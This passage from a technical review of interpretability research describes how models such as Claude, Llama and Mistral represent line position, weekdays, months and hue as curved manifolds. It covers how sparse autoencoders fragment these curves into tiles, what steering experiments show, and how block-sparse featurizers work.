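Ripples also appear in a simulation that uses no Fourier analysis. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled closed curve. In three dimensions, the curve resembles the seam of a baseball, a shape that also appears in other researchers' plots of hues, dates and years. Olah had predicted such ripples, and Gorton later observed them in curve detectors in InceptionV1.

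Unlike the Fourier curve, the simulated curves generally have no single linear map that moves every point to the next. In the five-dimensional example, the Fourier curve's map rotates the first pair of coordinates by 30° and the second pair by 60°. Claude's boundary heads rely on a map of this kind to line up the character count with the line width.

### Dimension, resolution and the width of tiles

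Extra dimensions make neighbouring values easier to tell apart. In the table's example, the distance between neighbours is 0.42 in three dimensions, 0.68 in five, 0.86 in seven and 1 in eleven. The first two extra dimensions add 0.26, while the last four add only 0.14. Because the gains shrink, it makes sense for a network that has to fit many variables into one activation to use fewer dimensions and accept some ringing.

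A single dimension would be worse than any of these. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a network representing 150 counts on one line must either crowd them together or make the activations for high counts very long. Extra length helps little because the network's normalization steps rescale activations. Claude uses about six dimensions for the character count but only about two for the number of characters remaining, which has a smaller range. Over Claude's first few layers, the similarities for the character count become more sharply peaked and the ringing becomes stronger, as expected from the construction for a more precise representation.

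The character count can be estimated more precisely than the width of a single tile would suggest. At the end of the aluminum prompt, two latents are active. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, and the other between 45 and 65. Each range is 20 characters wide, yet probes estimate the count with a typical error of about five. As with the hue latents, the relative activations of the two latents give a finer position than either latent alone.

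A change in tile width along the curve is more informative. If tiles become twice as wide and twice as far apart, their strengths change half as fast with position, so the same amount of noise in the strengths causes twice the error in position. The widening of Claude's tiles therefore suggests that its count becomes less precise towards the end of long lines, provided the noise, which nobody has measured, does not shrink.

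The widening may come from the way Claude counts. Gurnee and colleagues found that its counting heads multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Errors in the correction would add up over a long line. The sparsity penalty is probably not the reason, since the response curves of the labelled probes widen too.

### Where the shape comes from

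The example assumed that neighbours should be similar, and two groups have proposed general explanations for why they would be in a real network. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Alexander Modell and colleagues (2025) propose that cosine similarity encodes a feature's intrinsic geometry, so the similarity of two activations indicates how far apart their values are along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues cite Dhruva Karkada and colleagues (2026) for the finding that symmetries in the statistics of language produce curved representations, in which distances reflect uncertainty between values.

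If similarity encodes distance, ringing limits the range over which an analyst can use it. In five dimensions, a similarity of 0.77 corresponds only to one step, but similarity stops falling after four steps, so a small value can correspond to more than one distance. Adding up short steps along the curve is safer than converting one long-range similarity into a distance.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested how word statistics can produce a circle. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia, then trained a small network to compress each list of words into fewer numbers and reconstruct the list from them. This network is also an autoencoder, but it compresses its input, and the paper studies the network itself rather than using it to interpret another model.

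Months that are close in the calendar appear together more often, so January occurs with February and December more than with August. The principal components of the raw word lists already place the months on a circle. With 1,000 numbers per passage, the network's directions for the twelve months also formed a circle.

Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between directions in superposition can help a network when words occur together, although the usual account treats it as noise to be minimized. The direction for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so each helps reconstruct the other. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, which keeps the network from falsely detecting it.

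The circle depends on the network having few dimensions. In a smaller test with twelve artificial features whose correlations form a ring, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it put them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favoured arrangements that exploit correlations. In the Wikipedia network, the months lost their structure at a width where Roman numerals were still in order.

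This account fits words that can appear in the same passage. It does not carry over directly to a character count, which has only one true value at each token. But uncertainty could play a similar role. If a network cannot determine whether a line has 42 or 43 characters, it would be useful to represent both counts and place their representations close together.

Prieto and colleagues also describe structures that do not come from correlated inputs. They trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using the 1,000 most populous cities and showing each pair only once. A linear probe on the network's city representations predicted the coordinates of cities it had not seen, with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept only the directions for these coordinates, and to 22.4% when they removed only those directions. They call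 such features value-coding, because the network represents a number and calculates with it.

A plot alone doesn't show whether a ring of month latents reflects a calendar variable that the network uses in calculations, or just that neighbouring months appear in the same texts. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the words' co-occurrences follow the same pattern as the ring. This is easiest in their small networks, where they know the features and control the data. They leave larger models to future work.

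### Whether the arrangement carries extra information

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that a list of latents doesn't fully describe a network, even if every latent has an accurate label and the reconstruction is perfect. In the post's thought experiment, someone receives the list and knows when each latent fires, but not where its direction points. They build a copy of the activation space by giving the latents random, nearly perpendicular directions. The copy has the same features, but the days of the week no longer lie in order around a circle, and the copy would be harder for a network to use.

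Superposition explains how a space can hold many directions but, according to the post, not why the days should be in order. Apollo Research gives two more reasons to think that the placement of latents matters. Maps that place similar latents near each other contain much recognizable structure, and when a latent splits in a larger dictionary, the new latents' positions are related to their meanings. The post also warns that circles may just be the easiest structures to notice, since they fit in a plane.

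The post argues that sending the whole decoder matrix along with the list would not explain the group, because a huge table of numbers is not an explanation. It also argues that superposition does not account for the ordered circle of days, even when correlations between features are included. The results of Prieto and colleagues weaken this second argument, at least for months, because the order of the months in their network follows from correlations. The dates and colours in Gemini are also evidence against it, since the strengths alone recovered their order. Neither result covers the map of cities, where the arrangement is used for a calculation and no inputs are correlated.

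The post suggests, more radically, that latents may be by-products of another kind of structure. In its example, sentences sit in a space where the distance between two sentences matches the difference in their meaning. A sentence about blue boats is close to other sentences about boats and to other sentences about blue things. A clustering method would find both groups, even though the space is built from distances rather than groups. Tiles on a curve could be a similar by-product. Apollo Research offers no replacement theory and presents these ideas as a direction for research.

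### From tiles to curve

The order of the values is the safest thing to infer from a group of tiles, if overlapping latents link the whole range and the full activations show the same order. The order also depends less on the choice of SAE than the latents do. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types and found that their decoder directions matched poorly and their latents' activations on random inputs matched only slightly better. On inputs from a single manifold, however, the activations matched closely. All these SAEs were trained on the same layer of Llama, so their agreement shows that the geometry is stable at that layer but doesn't show that Llama uses it.

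A ring in a plot is weaker evidence that a variable is cyclic. Twelve points on a line with the same target similarities as before (1 for a point with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0 otherwise) can look like a ring with a gap. If we plot their two largest components without subtracting the average, the line bends until its ends are 0.50 apart in a figure 1.07 wide, even though the ends have a target similarity of 0. Something similar may explain why the years of the 20th century form a circle in GPT-2, even though 1900 does not follow 1999. An analyst can check whether a curve closes by comparing the first and last values in the full activations.

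The number of latents is a poor guide to the curve's dimension. The activation strengths of the eight hue latents spread over eight dimensions, although the circle spans only two. The span of the decoder directions is a better guide, but it is too small if the group is missing latents and too large if it includes latents that do not belong. If part of the curve seems to have no latents, the search may have missed them, as co-occurrence clustering missed the month latent for May.

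The borders between tiles are the least reliable part of these plots, because they can often shift without changing the SAE's loss. The plots also can't show whether positions between the tiles affect what the network does. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the network's behavior.

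## Whether the weekday circle is used and whether it is continuous

Researchers have run such tests most thoroughly on the days of the week. It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Do the activations for the seven days form a circle?
- Does the model compute with the circle, for example to work out which day comes three days after Friday?
- Do points between two days represent anything?

Several models represent the weekdays in a circle, but that alone doesn't show that they use it, because word statistics can be enough to put the days in order. A model could also calculate with the seven positions without ever using the space between them.

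### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Pairing each of the seven days with offsets of one to seven days gives 49 prompts. A similar task with months has 144.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
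| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but does no better than chance at arithmetic with them. The two larger models can do this arithmetic but fail when the same problems are written in symbols, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so their success does not come from a general ability to do modular arithmetic. Mistral gets 18 weekday problems wrong, all with offsets of three days or more, and 13 of its wrong answers are one day early.

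Engels and colleagues then changed the day inside the model. They took the activations at the word for the day, kept the first five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to a circle on which day α, counting from Monday as 0, is at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

For each prompt, they moved the activation to another day's point on this circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, which removes other traces of the original day. If the model then answers as if the prompt had named the new day, the plane contains the information about the day that later layers need.

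They measured how far the logit of the new answer rose relative to the old one, in 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. For comparison, they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the new day. In early layers, moving the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components, but that comparison is uneven because replacing only those components left the rest of the activation in place, including any second representation of the original day.

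Interventions in the plane found by clustering SAE latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, they brought the average logit difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the plane fitted to the prompts (lower is stronger). The plane from the latents transferred better to layer 6. When both layer-8 planes were used there, it still gave −2.32, while the other had almost no effect.

In a further test on layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues placed the activation at 100 angles and at distances from the circle's center ranging from zero to twice the radius. They concluded from the model's answers that the angle encodes the day.

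These experiments show that later layers get the day named in the prompt from the plane. They provide less evidence about how the model uses that information. A model could treat the seven points as labels and look up a number for each, in which case swapping one point for another would work just as well if Tuesday were opposite Monday on the circle.

### Addition in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, which later layers convert to February. It does not rotate August's position by half a turn around the month circle.

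The researchers first located the calculation. For each part of a problem, they trained a search for a small subspace that would change only that part when copied from one prompt to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18 (the layer's block of neurons), subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions passed this test in 93% to 99% of cases for months, weekdays and hours. Just after the MLP, the researchers could no longer cleanly separate the starting value from the offset, but they could copy the answer.

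The strongest evidence comes from copying between different tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. It did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly on its own. When they copied the result of a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting those where it answered 114 instead of 14. It never answered with a month.

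Sums that lead to the same month also stayed distinct. Both 3 and 15 correspond to March, but copying their activations produced different numbers. Rotation around a circle of twelve months would have erased this difference. When the model gave the wrong month, the copied activation still contained the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many errors arise when the model converts the sum back to a month.

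Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, much like those Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers in GPT-J. For instance, one neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Addition with months and weekdays uses subsets of the same neurons.

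The model uses circles to add, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. At the last token, a probe detects no reliable weekday or month circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer has already appeared at layer 18.

The model's mistakes also suggest that the cycle has a beginning and an end. When the sum stayed within the first cycle, accuracy was 100% for months, 95% for weekdays and 100% for hours. When it went past the end, accuracy fell to 55%, 65% and 61%. A model that added by rotating around a circle should be equally accurate in both cases. But the sums that went past the end also involved larger offsets on average, which may account for part of the drop.

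The weekday results are harder to interpret than those for months and hours. Copying between tasks works best when Monday counts as 5, but steering works best when Saturday counts as 0. Feucht and colleagues call this "messy" and do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the days, but they are still confident that the shared neurons help compute the answer.

### How far the two accounts conflict

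The two sets of results are mostly compatible because they concern different stages of the computation. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the word for the day, and the effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the day to the last token. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token at layer 18. A circle can carry the identity of the day up to that layer even if the model then adds in base ten.

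Engels and colleagues took Mistral's activations at the last token in layer 25 and subtracted everything that the starting day and the offset could explain separately. The remainder formed a clean circle of answers, which is consistent with the late appearance of the answer circle in Llama.

Engels and colleagues claim that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does not compute the sum by rotating the weekday or month circle. Mistral could still work differently, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model. They also tested only adding forwards, which leaves open how a model would find the month four months before July or count the months between two dates.

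### Evidence for a continuous circle

Base-ten addition does not settle whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues noted that the days in their plots sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, so they tested phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral, the early version moved the activation for "Monday" towards Sunday, and the late version moved it towards Tuesday, as would be expected if the circle represents time continuously. The SAE cluster in Mistral also placed "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday.

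Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether moving along a curve through the weekday activations changes the model's output smoothly. To build the curve, they asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and joined the seven averages with a smooth closed curve.

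They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the seven days, with one extra category for all other tokens. To measure the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q, they used the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The outputs also form a ring, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbours of the correct day. Distances between days along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when the researchers used straight-line distances between activations. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. These correlations cover only the days and months themselves, not the points between them.

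Wurgaft and colleagues tested the points between weekdays by steering the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order, so a path from Monday to Thursday went through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability often jumped between non-adjacent days, and at times an unrelated token became more likely than any day.

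The researchers also measured how far the outputs were from the curve of natural outputs. The average distance was 0.34 for steering along the weekday curve and 0.93 for steering along straight lines. They then reversed the procedure and searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The resulting path resembled the curve through the activations, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

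This is good evidence that the order of the days affects the output, and that steering along the curve works better than cutting across it. It is weaker evidence that points between days are meaningful. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, which presents the same experiments, describes seven clusters arranged in a circle in both the activations and the outputs. The parts of the curve between the clusters come from the fitting procedure.

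We should also expect smooth outputs near the end of a network. Suppose the logits depend linearly on the activation, and the Tuesday logit minus the Monday logit goes from −4 at Monday's average activation to +4 at Tuesday's. If only these two days matter, the probability of Tuesday at quarter steps between the averages is 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The output changes smoothly even if the model never produces an activation between the two averages by itself.

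### Steering from an early layer

In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim steered at a much earlier layer. They fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2, moved the weekday word's activation around the curve in equal steps, and measured the effect near the end of the model. Most of their prompts were ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided arithmetic questions about days because these push the model to name one of seven answers, which could make the result look discrete.

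In Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed while the activation was near one day and changed quickly as it moved toward the next. Plotted against position on the circle, the response looks like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response. When the researchers steered at layer 2 and followed the effect from layer 3 to layer 31, the seven steps became more pronounced with depth, so the later layers sharpen the difference between days.

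To look at single points rather than whole steps, the researchers calculated how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity has seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extend outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, for changes in different directions.

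| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row describes the staircase, while the last row is more relevant to whether the points between days are unnatural. Earlier work found that activations from real inputs tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect, and that sensitivity is higher elsewhere. By this measure, the points between days look only slightly unnatural in Llama and no different from the days in GPT-2 XL. The researchers caution that nobody knows what causes these low-sensitivity regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

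The day names amplify the seven-peak pattern but do not fully explain it. Steering around the circle changes their logits a great deal, even in sentences where a day is a very unlikely next word, so the researchers removed 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. The overall effect became much smaller, but its seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same seven peaks. The tokens with the clearest pattern were not day names, and their output directions were not unusually similar to those of the day names.

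The team repeated the test on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, and again found steps at layer 2 and a smooth response at layer 28. But the two interventions differ in more than depth, because the early one changes the starting day at the word that names it, while the late one changes the answer at the last token. Steering the starting day worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and had stopped working by layer 22, while steering the answer had no effect before layer 18. This timing fits the account of Feucht and colleagues, in which the addition happens at layer 18.

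### Time of day and uncertainty

If points between days represent something, some inputs should produce activations there. Time of day is an obvious candidate for what they represent, given the shifts that Engels and colleagues found. *Spokes, not a Ring* recorded the activation at the day word in sentences that gave a day and a clock time, covering 22 different hours.

Times of day shifted the activations as expected, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If a day's 24 hours filled one seventh of the circle, the shifts would reach almost 26° in each direction. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represents clock time mainly along a separate direction, at 88° to the plane of the weekday circle.

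A steering experiment tested whether the small shifts matter. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the researchers calculated the average hour from the model's predictions. If the circle works like a clock for the week, moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day should change the predicted hour by 12 hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size along the separate direction from early to late moved the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. A random direction had almost no effect.

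Points between days could instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. The team wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the wording became more balanced, activations moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days, meaning the line from the circle's centre to that day's position. For pairs two days apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. The angle stayed close to a spoke, differing from it by about 0.2 of the spacing between days. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke.

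An even blend of the two days would also be closer to the centre, but its angle would be halfway between them. Activations for days two or three apart formed separate clusters, so a single blended state does not describe them well. The evidence is weakest for adjacent days, which have only an arc between them, because their spokes were too close for the clusters to separate cleanly.

### Weekday names in natural text

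Time and uncertainty are only two guesses about what the arcs could represent, so the researchers searched more broadly. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and analysed the other 32,799.

Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 of the circle's radius from their average, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the points in the plot seem to fill the space between the days. But the preceding text could cause this scatter by shifting all seven days together, in which case the scatter would not be evidence about the position of one day relative to another.

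The researchers separated these effects by replacing the last word of each excerpt with every other day, which gave seven versions with identical preceding text. They then subtracted the average of the seven from each version. The typical distance fell to 0.23, and the points formed seven distinct clusters. Context therefore mostly moves the whole circle without rotating it.

This test could find intermediate positions only if context shifted a named day into them. It did not include other time words, such as "weekend", which Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday. A complete account of the circle has to include "weekend", whether the word has a state of its own or the model represents it as a mixture of the two days.

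### Day latents as categories

If the model treats the days as seven separate states, a latent for Tuesday matches a real category and the SAE has not cut up a continuous variable. The borders between day latents would fall in the gaps between clusters, so they would be less arbitrary than on the evenly filled hue circle, where borders can rotate freely without changing the loss. There would be no reason for larger dictionaries to divide a day further, and in the largest GPT-2 SAE described earlier, each day still has a single latent of its own.

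The results on uncertainty also fit an older view of latents, in which a latent's direction represents a concept and its strength represents confidence. Seven spokes would count as reducible under Engels and colleagues' formal definition, because one line can contain all of Wednesday's activations and none from any other day. *Spokes, not a Ring* does not examine SAE latents, so these consequences are inferences.

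Describing the weekdays as seven categories would still leave out their order. This order shows in Mistral's mistakes, which are usually one day early, and in the probability that Llama assigns to neighbouring days.

Weekday latents also keep this order in a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents help to predict the outputs of several layers. In a 2026 experiment with one for Gemma 2 2B, the latents' average activations for the seven days formed a ring in calendar order. The latents seemed to separate the days far better than the model's own activations at layer 20 did, but most of this advantage disappeared after subtracting the average over all days, because a large shared component had made the model's activations look alike. The latents kept a more regular pattern, in which only neighbouring days had positive similarity. The experiment did not test steering or points between days, so the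 ring is compatible with both a continuous variable and seven separate states.

### Why hue and line position may differ

Weekdays are a special case because each tile covers a single day. The gap between two tiles is therefore also the gap between two days, and few words refer to anything between two days. *Spokes, not a Ring* acknowledges that such a variable is especially likely to look discrete.

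Claude's tiles for line position are much wider than one character, and ordinary text constantly produces character counts between their centres. Claude is unlikely to have a separate state for each of the 150 counts, because neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart in the activations. Ten states, one for each latent, would be too coarse to decide whether a word fits on the line.

Hue also has many values between the named ones, but the evidence is less clear. Steering along Llama's hue curve changes the output smoothly, but as with weekdays, this does not prove that the representation is continuous. Colour names could create states around red, orange and yellow, much as day names may for weekdays.

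*Spokes, not a Ring* leaves colour for future work, but its sensitivity test would apply directly. Researchers could steer around the hue circle from an early layer and look for minima in sensitivity. If the minima fell on the named colours, latents for red or orange might match categories in the model. If sensitivity were constant around the circle, the SAE would more likely have divided a continuous variable.

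## The costs of fragmentation and dictionaries built from subspaces

An SAE that tiles a curve can reconstruct it well but still be hard to use, because no single latent represents the whole variable. Researchers have described several practical problems caused by this fragmentation but have measured few of them directly. Some have also built dictionaries whose units are small subspaces, so that one unit can represent an entire curve.

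### What fragmentation costs

Of the problems fragmentation causes, misleading labels have the most direct evidence. Automatic labelling gives a language model some texts on which a latent fires and asks it for a description. Sinii and Balagansky compared such labels with the measured tuning curves of line-position latents and found that the labels often sounded plausible but missed the latent's role. They give examples rather than a score, and they did not check whether labels are more accurate for latents that aren't part of a tiling. People also have difficulty labelling these latents. Gurnee and colleagues read examples for dozens of latents that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could not tell them apart until they tested the latents on text with known line widths.

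Bhalla and colleagues argue, mostly on theoretical grounds, that strengthening one latent pushes an activation off the curve instead of moving it along. On a hue circle of radius 1, adding s times the direction of the latent at 90° to an activation at 0° moves it to the angle arctan(s), at a distance of √(1 + s²) from the centre. It reaches 45° at s = 1, where the distance is 1.4, and 80° at s = 5.7, where the distance is 5.8. It never reaches 90°, however large s is. Bhalla and colleagues do not measure how much this matters in practice. The closest evidence is the weekday experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, in which straight paths gave less natural outputs than paths along the curve, but the straight paths ran between average activations, not along latents.

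Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that tiling is one reason training runs produce different dictionaries, since many sets of tiles can cover the same curve. In the Gemini embeddings that Peng and colleagues studied, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared only about half of their directions, but nobody has measured how much of this difference comes from curves. Tiling does not always make dictionaries differ, because Claude's tiles for line position were very similar in dictionaries of different sizes.

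Dalili and Mahdavi add a cost in training data. For Mistral 7B, producing the activations takes about 25 times as long as training a dictionary on them. If only one of N latents can be active at a time, they prove that for every latent to fire at least once with probability 1 − δ, the SAE must see the feature at least

(N − 1) ln(N(1 − δ)/δ)

times. For 1,000 latents and a probability of 95%, this is about 9,800. They contrast this with the number of samples that is enough to estimate the feature's whole subspace, which grows only with the square of its dimension. For a circle, however, the comparison shows no saving. At an error of 10%, their formula for the subspace asks for about 600,000 samples, while 16 directions would cover the circle and need at least 86 samples to fire once each. The first number may be far more than necessary and the second may be too few, but the argument has force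 only for features with many dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a more general problem, which they call the "complexity tax". Latents can describe a model's computation correctly but in a needlessly complicated way. To describe a boundary head in terms of latents, for example, we need a weight for every pair of a character-count latent and a line-width latent, which makes 100 weights if there are ten of each. In terms of curves, the head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other at a small offset. Gurnee and colleagues base this judgement on one detailed case and do not measure the tax.

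They also defend the latents, which led them to the curves after their first attempt with probes failed. They consider it an achievement to find any true and understandable description automatically. Working with curves took a lot of researchers' time and was possible only because the variables were easy to label, so they call for unsupervised methods for finding such structures.

### How a block-sparse featurizer works

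Fel and colleagues propose one such method, the block-sparse featurizer. It resembles a TopK SAE, but it switches groups of directions on and off together. It processes an activation x in five steps:

1. A linear encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers and divides the list into blocks of equal size, for example three numbers each.
2. The featurizer calculates each block's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
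3. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.
4. Inside the blocks it keeps, it leaves every number unchanged, whether positive or negative.
5. The decoder multiplies each number by its own direction and adds up the results.

The reconstruction is therefore

x̂ = Σ D_g z_g, summed over the k active blocks

where z_g is the list of numbers in block g and the columns of D_g are the block's directions. The sparsity budget limits how many blocks are active, but not how many coordinates a block uses.

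One block with two directions reconstructs the hue circle exactly. For a hue at angle θ, the block's coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, so its norm is always 1 and it is active for every hue, whereas the eight-latent SAE switches from one pair of latents to the next. More blocks cannot reduce the error, so there is no incentive to learn finer tiles. The block also works when hues vary in strength, a variation that stopped ReLU SAEs from tiling the thick ring. Its norm then gives the strength, and the ratio of its coordinates gives the hue.

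The coordinates must be signed, because a ReLU would confine the block to a wedge of the plane. But the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own, because we can rotate the axes inside a block without changing its norm or its contribution to the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore use the block's norm to see where a concept is present, and the principal components of the block's contributions to see how the concept varies.

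They derive the method from a model of how activations arise. In this model, each block is off with probability 1 − π. Otherwise its coordinates fall anywhere in a ball of volume V with equal probability, and the activation also contains random noise with variance σ². The most probable code then minimizes

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² ln(V(1 − π)/π)

The penalty for a block is the same wherever its coordinates lie in the ball. This justifies counting blocks, but the penalty does not reflect that a ring occupies only part of the ball. A block can recover the plane that contains a ring, but an analyst still has to check whether the points in that plane form a ring, a filled disk or two unrelated lines.

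Fel and colleagues built three variants. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the decoder's transpose, scaled by one learned number, as the encoder. The group lasso version replaces the limit of k blocks with a penalty on the sum of the norms, and shrinks every block by a learned threshold.

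### Recovery of known manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested these variants on the same synthetic benchmark as the TopK SAE described earlier. For each manifold, they found the block whose firing best predicted the manifold's presence and measured how much of the manifold's variance that block explained. They also tested two recent methods with multidimensional units and modified versions of both.

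| Method | Mean R² as published | Mean R² after modification |
|---|---|---|
| Three block-sparse variants | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 | 0.88 |

SMixAE, which divides its code among small "experts", improved when Fel and colleagues allowed signed coordinates and selected experts by norm. The mixture of factor analyzers fails because it assumes that each activation comes from one local region, so when several manifolds are present, it averages the candidate regions. Adding the contributions of its subspaces, rather than averaging, fixed most of the problem.

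The benchmark favours block-sparse featurizers because its data are sums of low-dimensional shapes, exactly as their model assumes. The researchers also reported each method's results at its best settings, which nobody could choose this way for a real network. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the Grassmannian version on a similar collection with one fixed setting, and it scored lower, at 0.77. It still beat an SAE of the same size whose latents were grouped after training. When they made some features occur together, the featurizer's score did not change, but the scores of the two grouping methods fell from 0.60 to 0.41 and from 0.65 to 0.59. Grouping latents by firing patterns can merge features just because they tend to appear in the same inputs.

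### Results on vision models

InceptionV1 allows a direct comparison with earlier work, because its curve neurons and Gorton's SAE latents both tile orientation. Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional Grassmannian block that stays active for curves at every orientation. They rotated a drawn curve through 360° and separated the block's response into waves. The wave that repeats once per turn accounts for 59% of the variance, the one that repeats twice for 18%, and the one that repeats three times for 12%. When they fed the block a plain orientation circle with matched random noise, the two faster waves accounted for only 0.04% each. The twice-per-turn wave may explain why some curve neurons respond equally to curves facing opposite ways.

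Fel and colleagues conclude that the many SAE latents for curves are an artifact of the SAE. Their block shows that one subspace can hold the whole range of orientations. But InceptionV1's own neurons also divide that range, so the result doesn't establish that later layers read the curve as a whole.

Fel and colleagues looked for blocks that respond to lighting in DINOv3, a newer image model. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun, and found one block whose norm followed the brightness of the scene and another that tracked the amount of cast shadow, regardless of the object's identity. Since the norm is a single number, its match with brightness does not by itself show that a multidimensional unit is needed. They do not report how an SAE represents the same scenes.

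Blocks also identified ImageNet classes better than single latents did, but part of this advantage may come from extra fitting. The researchers used labelled images to fit the best direction within each block, while each SAE latent had only its own direction.

Finally, they steered the image generator SDXL by asking for an object, such as a pretzel, and setting one block to different positions. Activations inside a block followed a curved surface, so they first fitted a grid to that surface and then steered from point to point. The pretzels changed shape, and similar experiments varied hats and cups of coffee. The images illustrate how a block can guide steering, but the paper gives no measure of how natural they are compared with images from steering single latents.

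### Comparing methods and choosing a block size

We can't choose the best dictionary by reconstruction error. Fel and colleagues found that explained variance rises with the number of blocks, the number allowed to be active and the size of each block, so a larger model nearly always appears better. They first estimated how much accuracy is needed by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely. Classifying images and outlining objects worked almost as well with 80% of the variance intact, but estimating depth required about 90%.

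They then compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a chosen accuracy. The total includes which blocks are active, their coordinates, a correction for the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Using blocks can save many bits in identifying what is active. With 16,384 blocks of three directions each, identifying 16 active blocks takes about 180 bits. For an SAE with the same number of directions and active coordinates, identifying 48 active latents out of 49,152 takes about 545 bits.

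Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions for the Grassmannian version. For the vanilla version, the best size was between one and three dimensions, and a one-dimensional block is a single direction. Fel and colleagues write that the minima were shallow, so they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

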